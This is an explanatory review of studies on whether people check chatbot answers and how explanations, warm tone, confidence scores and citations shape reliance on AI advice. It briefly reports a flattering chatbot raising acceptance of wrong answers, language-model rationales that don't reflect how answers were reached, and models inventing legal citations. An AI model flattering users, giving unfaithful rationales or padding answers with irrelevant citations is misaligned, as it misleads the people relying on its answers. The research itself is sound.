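*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) recorded what people did when they could check a chatbot's answers however they liked. In the experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links. Participants could ask it more questions, press a button for a Google search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

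Whether people checked was largely a matter of habit. Eighty-two people visited pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether someone visited such a page. People who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to do so.

What people said about checking didn't match the records well. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 visited non-AI pages for some questions and not others.

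Even with access to a search engine, participants' odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, after adjusting for other factors. Search access therefore didn't eliminate overreliance, but we can't tell how much it helped because there was no comparison group without it.

Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict better answers, probably because of how the researchers chose the questions. They looked for topics on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were common misleading answers from search results. For instance, bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in 2001, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and several websites say elephants passed it first. Someone who checked could easily find a page that confirmed the error. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages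 people opened.

People who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI with another. Their own analysis gives little support for this advice, because individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI pages than usual. The people who used several AI tools may have been better at this kind of task.

The experiment also tested a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Compared with the neutral version, it roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with wrong answers (p = 0.03) and with right ones (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that one was significant, but the two effects were almost the same size. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, much as a fluent explanation does. It had no measurable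 effect on how often they checked.

These participants probably checked more than ordinary users would. They knew the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install it.

### Habituation, lost time and rejected answers

Bo and colleagues raise the possibility that people will stop noticing a standing warning. They compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who obeys the disclaimer and checks every answer will find nothing wrong in 19 checks out of 20, which is a good reason to stop checking.

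None of these experiments lasted long enough to test for habituation. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer four times, and Yu and colleagues' saw the panel twice. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people were as likely to visit outside pages for later questions as for earlier ones, but there were only six questions. The medical students' indifference to ChatGPT's standard notice might reflect habituation, or the notice may never have had any effect. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording or showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely, though the second option requires predicting the errors.

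Designs that force people to think also take longer to use. Implied answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice for the jars, relative to the time spent on their first estimates, but didn't improve their decisions. Highlighting also slowed people down. The disclaimer added little time and had the best results on the logic questions, so spending more time doesn't necessarily improve judgement.

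Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and takes 30 seconds to check each answer would spend ten minutes a day on compulsory checks. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, they would catch at most one error a day on average. A developer could limit compulsory checks to subjects such as medicines, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how people respond to warnings on riskier and safer subjects.

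The best-supported objection is that people also reject right answers. On the logic questions, highlighting reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points and right advice by 14. If those effects are real and apply to 1,000 pieces of advice that contradict the user's first answer, 5% of them wrong, highlighting would prevent 9 accepted errors and lead people to reject 133 more right answers, or about 15 for each error prevented. The disclaimer's effects on the jar estimates imply a similar trade-off, with about 14 pieces of helpful advice rejected for each piece of unhelpful advice avoided. Only the disclaimer's results on the logic questions suggest that people could reject more errors without also rejecting more right answers.

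People's own doubts can be just as indiscriminate. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. When participants thought a question was too hard for it, they were more likely to reject both its wrong answers and its right ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall.

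## Decision-support tools and pooled analyses

Many experiments on explanations use decision-support tools, such as those that recommend refusing a loan or prescribing a drug. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which, as with chatbots, adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Newer experiments measure this effect for explanations written by language models, and researchers now have enough studies of older kinds of explanation to pool the results.

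### Explained drug recommendations

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested AI explanations on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student made 15 decisions, 3,855 in total. The task was to choose the right medicine for a patient from five options, although the paper calls these diagnostic decisions.

For each patient, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines based on how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without its medical reasoning, and divided the points again. The researchers paid them under a rule that made their expected payment highest when they reported their true beliefs. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on a test beforehand.

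The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right medicine after seeing the advice.

| AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the paper by Khanna and colleagues, reported smaller effects in its abstract: a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 points when it was wrong. At the tool's true accuracy of 73.4%, these figures imply a net gain of 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6), while the figures in the table imply 3.3 points. The draft's own results table also has the larger figures, so the net gain was probably about 3 points.

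The gain and the loss are similar in size in both versions. This suggests that explanations mainly made advice more influential, whether it was right or wrong, and that they raised average accuracy because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, adding explanations would lower accuracy for a tool that was right less than about 44% of the time, based on the effects in the table, or less than about 52%, based on the draft's smaller effects.

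Khanna and colleagues also used how far each student's view moved to infer how accurate the student believed the AI to be. A student with no idea of the answer, who gives each medicine 20%, should give 73% to the one the AI recommends. A student who gives it 88% is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time. On average, explanations raised this implied accuracy from 84% to 88% when the advice was right and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong. The rises are almost equal, as one would expect if explanations changed the students' threshold more than their discrimination.

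Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself. Among students who had favoured the right medicine before getting wrong advice, the average probability they gave it fell from 79.9% to 35.7% when the advice came without an explanation, and to 21.3% when it came with one. Removing the explanations would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the harm.

In this task, a student who rejected correct advice usually favoured a wrong medicine, so rejecting correct advice was about as bad as accepting wrong advice. A small net gain in accuracy could be enough for a student who must choose one of five drugs but too little for the man on warfarin, who can call a pharmacist instead.

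Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations led to a loss of 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without them. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages amplify the harm. But students who saw percentages with an explanation still gave the right medicine a higher probability than those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (11.6% compared with 7.3%). Given the standard errors in the draft, the difference between the two losses could also be due to chance.

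### Who loses from a wrong explanation

Explanations affected stronger and weaker students differently. Students whose first answers were accurate but unsure gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice. Students who were less accurate but confident gained 14.9 points and lost 3.7 points, respectively. This is probably because the accurate students had more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. The 12.4-point loss has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

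Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations selectively, either when the AI is very confident or to less competent doctors. They value the second policy at $2.59 billion a year worldwide, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining everything to everyone. These amounts don't follow from the stated assumptions. With 500 million decisions a year and $11,000 per error, a gain of 3.3 points would be worth about $182 billion, a hundred times the $1.82 billion estimate. The ranking of the policies may still hold, but it depends on uncertain differences between groups of students.

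Another trial with medical students had less favorable results. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave AI explanations to 111 novices. Misleading explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If this result holds generally, explanations could lower overall accuracy even when the AI is usually right.

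Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a study of skin conditions by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), explanations written by a language model made lay users more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary care doctors benefited in both cases. Xu, quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, said that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the easiest for it to mislead. When the AI was wrong, both lay users and doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion first.

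But even clinicians can miss an error that the explanation exposes. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes an experiment with deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. Clinicians who used these models were 61.7% accurate, 11.3 percentage points below their accuracy without AI. Clinicians who also saw which factors the model had used, including irrelevant ones such as body fat, were still 9.1 points below that baseline, so the explanations prevented only about a fifth of the loss.

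### Persuasive reasons for rejecting an idea

In September 2026, Wright reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that explanations had made experienced evaluators follow an AI more often without improving their decisions. The report was based on a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), described in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, in which 228 participants screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. The proposals had been submitted to a competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social ventures. Seventy-two participants were experts (MIT Solve staff, sponsors or reviewers), and 156 were screeners from the wider community.

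The screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or that recommendation with a written rationale.

Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a matter of judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw the rationale. Seeing the rationale made no significant difference when the recommendation was based on a factual criterion. Experts and non-experts responded similarly, unlike the doctors and lay users in Xu and colleagues' study. A persuasive rationale may have had more influence on matters of judgement because no fact on the application form could settle them.

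*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and colleagues, 2025) reported on 3,002 decisions from the same experiment. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, particularly when rejecting a proposal. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but the rationales did not improve decisions further.

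A later abstract, which the research group TECHNIS published for a seminar in November 2026, is less favourable to the rationales. Recommendations alone improved decisions, as judged against an independent panel of experts, but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who saw rationales were more likely to follow GPT-4's recommendations to reject, and they turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Rationales added nothing useful to a bare recommendation in any of the accounts, but the accounts differ on whether people with rationales still did better than people with no AI.

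Lane and colleagues argue that the rationales replaced screeners' own checking. Their mouse-click data give this some support. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. But they may have looked more closely because they already disagreed, as may people who open a chatbot's links. The quality measure is also limited because an expert panel's verdict on a matter of judgement is itself an opinion.

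### Talking to the explanation

A chatbot can also explain another AI system's recommendation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared this form of explainable AI (XAI) with a conventional display of explanations. The 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income and credit history. They decided first alone and then again after seeing an AI's prediction.

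Some participants explored the prediction on a dashboard. It could show, for example, which facts had mattered most or the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Others got the same kinds of explanation through conversation. In one version, language models handled the conversation, so people could ask questions in their own words and get fluent replies.

Conversation modestly improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard. But people relied too much on the AI with both designs, and the fluent replies made this worse. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. The man on warfarin might get the same feeling if he asked his chatbot three follow-up questions about the stomach lining and got detailed answers that never mentioned the bleeding.

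### Wrong scores for good applicants

Most of these experiments test whether people accept or reject a recommendation. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, also measured partial influence. They asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants from their CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low, so an applicant who deserved 80 would have got 48. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

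The researchers measured reliance by how far each person's rating was from the algorithm's score. People's ratings were further from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, which shows that they noticed something was wrong. But people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. Explanations had little effect on how closely people followed accurate scores.

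Explanations seem to have strengthened only the wrong advice, which looks worse than a general increase in influence, but the measure may account for this pattern. When a score was accurate, a person who read the CV carefully would give a similar rating anyway, so an explanation could bring the two only slightly closer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations can make people less likely to correct a wrong score than that they affect only wrong scores.

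Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought an explanation would make a bad score more surprising by showing people where it conflicted with the CV. Surprise did help people depart from bad scores, but the explanations didn't make people more surprised.

### How a meta-analysis combines results

A single experiment can be misleading because it was small or used an unusual task. A meta-analysis combines many experiments in three steps:

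1. It converts each result to a common scale. One such scale is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. If one group gets 70% of decisions right, the other gets 67% and the standard deviation is 15 points, the difference is 0.2.
2. It averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In a random-effects analysis, each result has a weight of 1 ÷ (v + τ²), where v is its uncertainty due to chance and τ² is the variation in true effects between experiments.
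3. It checks how much the results disagree. The statistic I² estimates the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose among set options, and researchers could count the correct choices. Haag compared people who had an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had no help, and then with people who had only the prediction. The first comparison included 4,589 participants and the second included 7,706.

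People given an AI prediction and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people without help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than people given the prediction alone (0.01 to 0.16). Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with both would do better than about 70% of people without help and 54% of people with the prediction alone. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 0.09 means 1.4 more correct decisions out of 100.

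*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Expressed as a standardised difference between two groups of equal size, the correlation would be about 0.4, several times larger than the effect on performance in Haag's second comparison.

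That contrast fits the experiments in which explanations persuaded people without making them more accurate, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A correlation may only show that people who find a system easy to understand also trust it, perhaps because they like it or already know the subject. Atf and Lewis also included a very mixed set of studies. Seventeen were about data governance and ethics, and 30 measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, which don't readily yield a correlation. The average is therefore weak evidence that adding an explanation causes trust to rise by any particular amount.

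In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 90% of the time and a pair that is right 85% of the time would fit this pattern.

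The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created something. Combinations also did well when the person working alone was more accurate than the AI. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference to how the combination compared with the better of the two working alone.

| Pooled analysis | Comparison | Average result |
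|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | Explainability and trust | Correlation of 0.20 |
| Haag | Accuracy with a prediction and explanation, compared with no help | +0.52 |
| Haag | Accuracy with a prediction and explanation, compared with the prediction alone | +0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Performance of person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |

### Why the studies differ

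Results differed widely between studies in Haag's comparison with no help (I² = 86%), so the average of 0.52 is a poor guide to what any particular tool would do. In the comparison with predictions alone, I² was 50%. Removing five unusual results cut it to 15% and left the average at 0.10. This small average effect is therefore fairly stable, although removing extreme results will always make the remaining ones look more alike.

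The kind of explanation didn't account for the differences. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations showing which features of the case mattered, 0.07 for those giving similar examples, and −0.02 for those describing what would change the prediction, but these figures didn't differ significantly. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the kind of explanation.

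Part of that fit is how much work an explanation saves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task from scratch, and people simply accepted the AI's decision. A meta-analysis that sorts explanations by type would group explanations that are hard to check with ones that are easy to check.

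The AI's error rate could also matter a great deal. If the effects in Khanna and colleagues' table stayed the same, the net gain would fall from 3.3 points to 0.7 with an AI that was wrong half the time, and rise to 5.7 with one that was wrong 5% of the time. Haag couldn't test the role of the AI's accuracy because too few studies reported the data he needed.

An average effect on accuracy also doesn't show whether users accepted more or fewer of the AI's errors, because gains from correct advice can offset losses from wrong advice.

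### Study quality

A treatment can look better than it is if, for example, researchers assign people to groups improperly or drop participants after seeing the results. Haag used a standard tool to rate each study's risk of this kind of bias. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

Compared with predictions alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. The low-risk figure wasn't significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06), so the best estimate of what explanations add is below 0.09.

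Study quality didn't have this effect on the comparison with no help, where the low-risk studies showed the larger benefit (0.62 compared with 0.37). Haag also found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, although tests for this can miss it. Some people in the prediction-only groups also saw a confidence score. Where that score was useful, the comparison with predictions alone understates what transparency features as a whole can add.

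### From classifiers to chatbots

Most of the pooled evidence concerns classifiers, models that assign a case to one of a few categories. Atf and Lewis say they focus on AI that doesn't generate text. Haag included only tasks with set options and three technical kinds of explanation. Someone using a classifier can usually see the case itself, such as a CV or a loan application, while the man on warfarin has only the chatbot's answer and whatever he looks up.

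The explanations are also produced differently. A feature-based explanation is calculated from the model and shows, for example, how much an applicant's income changed the prediction. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model's rationale is a plausible story that fits the answer and doesn't describe how the model reached it. The pooled figure of 0.09 therefore can't be used as an estimate for chatbot explanations.

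Prose may be more persuasive than charts and numbers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a language model turned technical explanations into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the originals in about nine in ten cases. The stories often greatly improved people's understanding of the model being explained, but didn't change how often they agreed with it. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, however, fluent replies increased overreliance. Convincing explanations therefore don't always change decisions, but chatbots may carry a greater risk of overreliance than the research on classifiers suggests.

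The experiments by Khanna and colleagues and by Lane and colleagues resemble chatbot use more closely because GPT-4 models generated the advice and reasons. But participants still judged a case they could read and chose from fixed options. In the medical experiment, they also recorded an opinion before seeing the advice, which many chatbot users don't do.

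## What users say and what they do outside experiments

Surveys, conversation logs and browsing records of ordinary AI use can show how often people look at the evidence a tool offers and which kinds of answer they prefer, but they seldom show which answers were right.

### What people say about checking

Before their experiment with screenshots of a chatbot's answers, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI tool at least once a month. 94.7% said they checked the answers sometimes but not always, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had said online. The least common were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots.

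The survey's 94.7% figure apparently includes anyone who uses at least one of seven ways of checking now and then, even if that means talking to a friend. Respondents reported how often they used each method, but not how often they checked overall. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 3.41 with a statement that they often double-check answers and 3.10 with a statement that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

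In the survey, 95.4% of respondents felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate. The later experiment gives little support for this confidence, since people from the same survey company's panel rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. Of the survey respondents, 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. The other 19% may have received none or not noticed it.

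*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots every day. About two-thirds (67.3%) agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, and only 36.6% agreed that they generally trusted its answers. Yet their satisfaction averaged 4.22 out of five on questions about whether chatbots helped with their tasks and were enjoyable to use. High satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that people trust it.

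Pyae also tested whether people who trust chatbots check them less. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Pyae concludes that people can trust chatbots and still check them routinely. But excluding five people who had given the same response to every question changed the correlation to −0.12 and the lower end of the interval to −0.28. A modest tendency for trusting people to check less would fit these data.

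Records of behaviour show the same pattern. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit outside pages. This relationship might not appear in self-reports if people who trust chatbots also like to think of themselves as careful.

### What "85% confident" means to users

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people in the US, aged 16 to 29, who used AI daily or weekly. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects, some with a confidence score of 85% or 30%. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. The table shows what four of their readings would mean for the man on warfarin if his chatbot had put "85% confident" under its answer.

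| What the user takes 85% to mean | What the man might conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that the advice is wrong, so he should call a pharmacist |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | The main advice is probably sound, though a detail or two may be off |
| How closely the answer follows its source | The advice is as good as the hospital leaflet |
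| The chatbot has already checked its answer | He has nothing left to check |

The last reading is the most dangerous. One participant said that if a chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another used the score as a designer would hope, to decide how much research to do. Several people switched between readings within one interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but they show that even a perfectly calibrated score could mislead some users.

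Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. In the later experiment, however, percentages produced the least trust of all the indicators. Stated preferences are evidently a weak guide to how people will respond to a display.

The interviewees also valued sources. Some wanted to inspect the evidence for themselves. One said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", which could reassure a user even without opening it. Another said she probably wouldn't check a link if she was in a rush. Participants preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage because they wouldn't have to search the page for it.

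### Replies in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, by Biswas and Lin, covers 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. They come from two collections. ShareChat consists of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to take part. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could in principle check. A language model sorted these replies into three kinds:

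- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging:** the user disputes the answer or offers a correction.
- **Accepting:** the user carries on without any visible doubt.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

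Software detected the chatbot appealing to research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but only 1.33% of answers contained a written web address. In a small audit, only 67% of the flagged answers contained such an appeal. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address.

Users probably saw more links than the 1.33% figure suggests, because the saved records don't include everything that was on the screen. Perplexity is a search tool that normally displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the records contained a web address. When a Perplexity answer cited something in words, the records had no link or source for it 39.8% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence of how often chatbots invoke authority than of how rarely they give users something to check.

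Whether an answer expressed uncertainty had little connection with what users did next. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. If 10 users would otherwise have checked for every 70 who accepted, a 10% rise means that 11 would check. In the ShareChat collection, the ratio of challenging to checking was higher after answers with a reasoning trace than after other answers, but in WildChat it was lower.

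Users checked and challenged answers more often when they included a web address. The links may have helped users find mistakes, but sceptical users may also have asked for links and stayed sceptical. The logs can't separate these explanations. Together, all eleven features of the answers predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). The topic, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted it a little better (0.59).

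Users' doubts were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 71% of answers or more. Few conversations were therefore close to the average rate of 28.7%.

The logs contain only messages and some details of the chatbot's answers, so they don't show clicks. Suppose the man on warfarin opened the hospital leaflet, found nothing about ibuprofen and then asked the chatbot for back stretches. His request would count as acceptance, just as it would if he had never opened the leaflet. If he closed the window and took the pill, the exchange wouldn't be in the data, because Biswas and Lin included only answers that got a reply.

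The logs also don't show which answers were wrong, and finding out would mean researching hundreds of thousands of claims. The 28.7% could therefore include many caught errors or many pointless challenges to correct answers. Much of the checking consists of questions like "Are you sure?", which don't verify a claim because they only send it back to the model that made it.

### Clicks on sources

The best measurements of clicking come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a 2025 study of 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. The table shows what people did right after visiting a results page. The last row is 100% minus the other rows.

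| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

People clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary and only the user's next action. They also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, by which time some of the links may have changed. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click on the summary's source.

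Summaries may appear mostly for searches that people can settle without clicking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* by reanalysing the same browsing data, adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. For short keyword searches, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were about half as high when a summary appeared. The gap narrowed as searches got longer, so it may be smaller for a full question about warfarin and ibuprofen. The data are still observational, and Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

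At a click rate of 1%, links can do little to reduce accepted errors. Suppose again that opening a link lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 80.5% to 63%, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. Links would then lower overall acceptance of wrong answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the links also reassured people who didn't open them, an equally small rise in acceptance among those people would cancel the benefit. The calculation underestimates the benefit if people mostly open links for the answers most likely to be wrong.

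Even people asked to judge an answer seldom open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT. Satisfaction was mostly above four out of five, including for chatbots with poorer sources. The sample is too small to compare the chatbots reliably, but the low click rates are consistent with the browsing data.

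Researchers using a specialised tool may check more as they get used to it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, which answers scientific questions with a cited report. Clicking on a citation opens a card on the same page with the passage that supports the claim. The rate at which users clicked on citations rose by 27% between their first query and their fourth.

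The passages take little effort to read, and people who look up scientific papers have more reason than most to care about evidence. However, users may open a passage out of interest in the paper rather than doubt about the answer. Haddad and colleagues treat clicks through to a paper as a sign that the answer was useful, because users who clicked through were more likely to return.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

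| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | People who say they check some answers but not all | 94.7% |
| Pyae | People who say they double-check before acting | 67.3% |
| Biswas and Lin | Answers that users questioned or disputed in their reply | 28.7% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits in which people clicked a source in an AI summary | 1% |

The first two rows count people and the last two count answers or visits, so the gap between them doesn't prove that people exaggerate how often they check. Someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say they sometimes check. If everyone did that, 100% of people in a survey would say they check, but a browsing study would record checks on only 1% of answers.

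To test whether people exaggerate how much they check, researchers need both people's own accounts and records of what the same people did, as Yazan and colleagues had. Their participants' accounts often didn't match the browsing records, but some participants may have checked more than they said.

Counting clicks on a tool's own links also misses a lot of checking, since nearly all the outside pages that people opened in the same experiment were ones the chatbot hadn't linked to. The man with the sore back could ignore every link and still phone a pharmacist. That would protect him, but the links would have helped only if they prompted the call. The low click rate is therefore more informative about citations as a transparency feature than the high rate of self-reported checking.

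### Votes for answers with more citations

Links can influence which answers people like even if nobody opens them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where visitors typed their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI search models and voted for the one they preferred.

The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that one answer beats another. A coefficient, β, measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. If two AI models are otherwise evenly matched and one answer is a single unit ahead on that feature, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β)). For the number of citations, on a normalised scale, β was 0.21, which gives a 55% chance, compared with 50% if β were zero.

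For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. β was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Both correspond to about a 57% chance of winning, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant relationship with the votes.

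This is the expected result if voters noticed the citations but seldom opened them. It doesn't prove that adding irrelevant citations would win votes, because the results are correlations. Models that search more widely cite more pages and may also write better answers. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of every kind. Many of the irrelevant citations were also near misses, where the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond its source.

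Specialists seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. After adjustment for length and content, researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer with one standard deviation more citations, and 1.8 points more likely to prefer one whose sources were one standard deviation more varied. Because the analysis separates variety from quantity, part of the penalty may fall on answers that cite the same few papers repeatedly.

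In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, the judges also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can see without opening the cited papers. The study didn't test whether specialists notice when a properly listed paper fails to support the claim, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about irrelevant citations.

Developers train models on preferences like these, so voters who reward irrelevant citations could lead models to add more of them. Replacing the voters with AI judges may not help. Hou and colleagues tested four language models as judges. None could open the sources, yet all four favoured varied citations more strongly than people did.

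### Invented cases in court

Court filings are the best-documented examples of people acting on hallucinations. Judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a filing cites, and courts often publish a decision when a cited case turns out not to exist. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

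Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such decisions, covering fake citations and other hallucinated content (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It contained 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By 10 October 2026, it contained 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Between the last two counts, it grew by about five entries a day. More use of AI, closer attention from judges and more thorough collection could all have contributed, so the growth doesn't show that individual users have become less careful.

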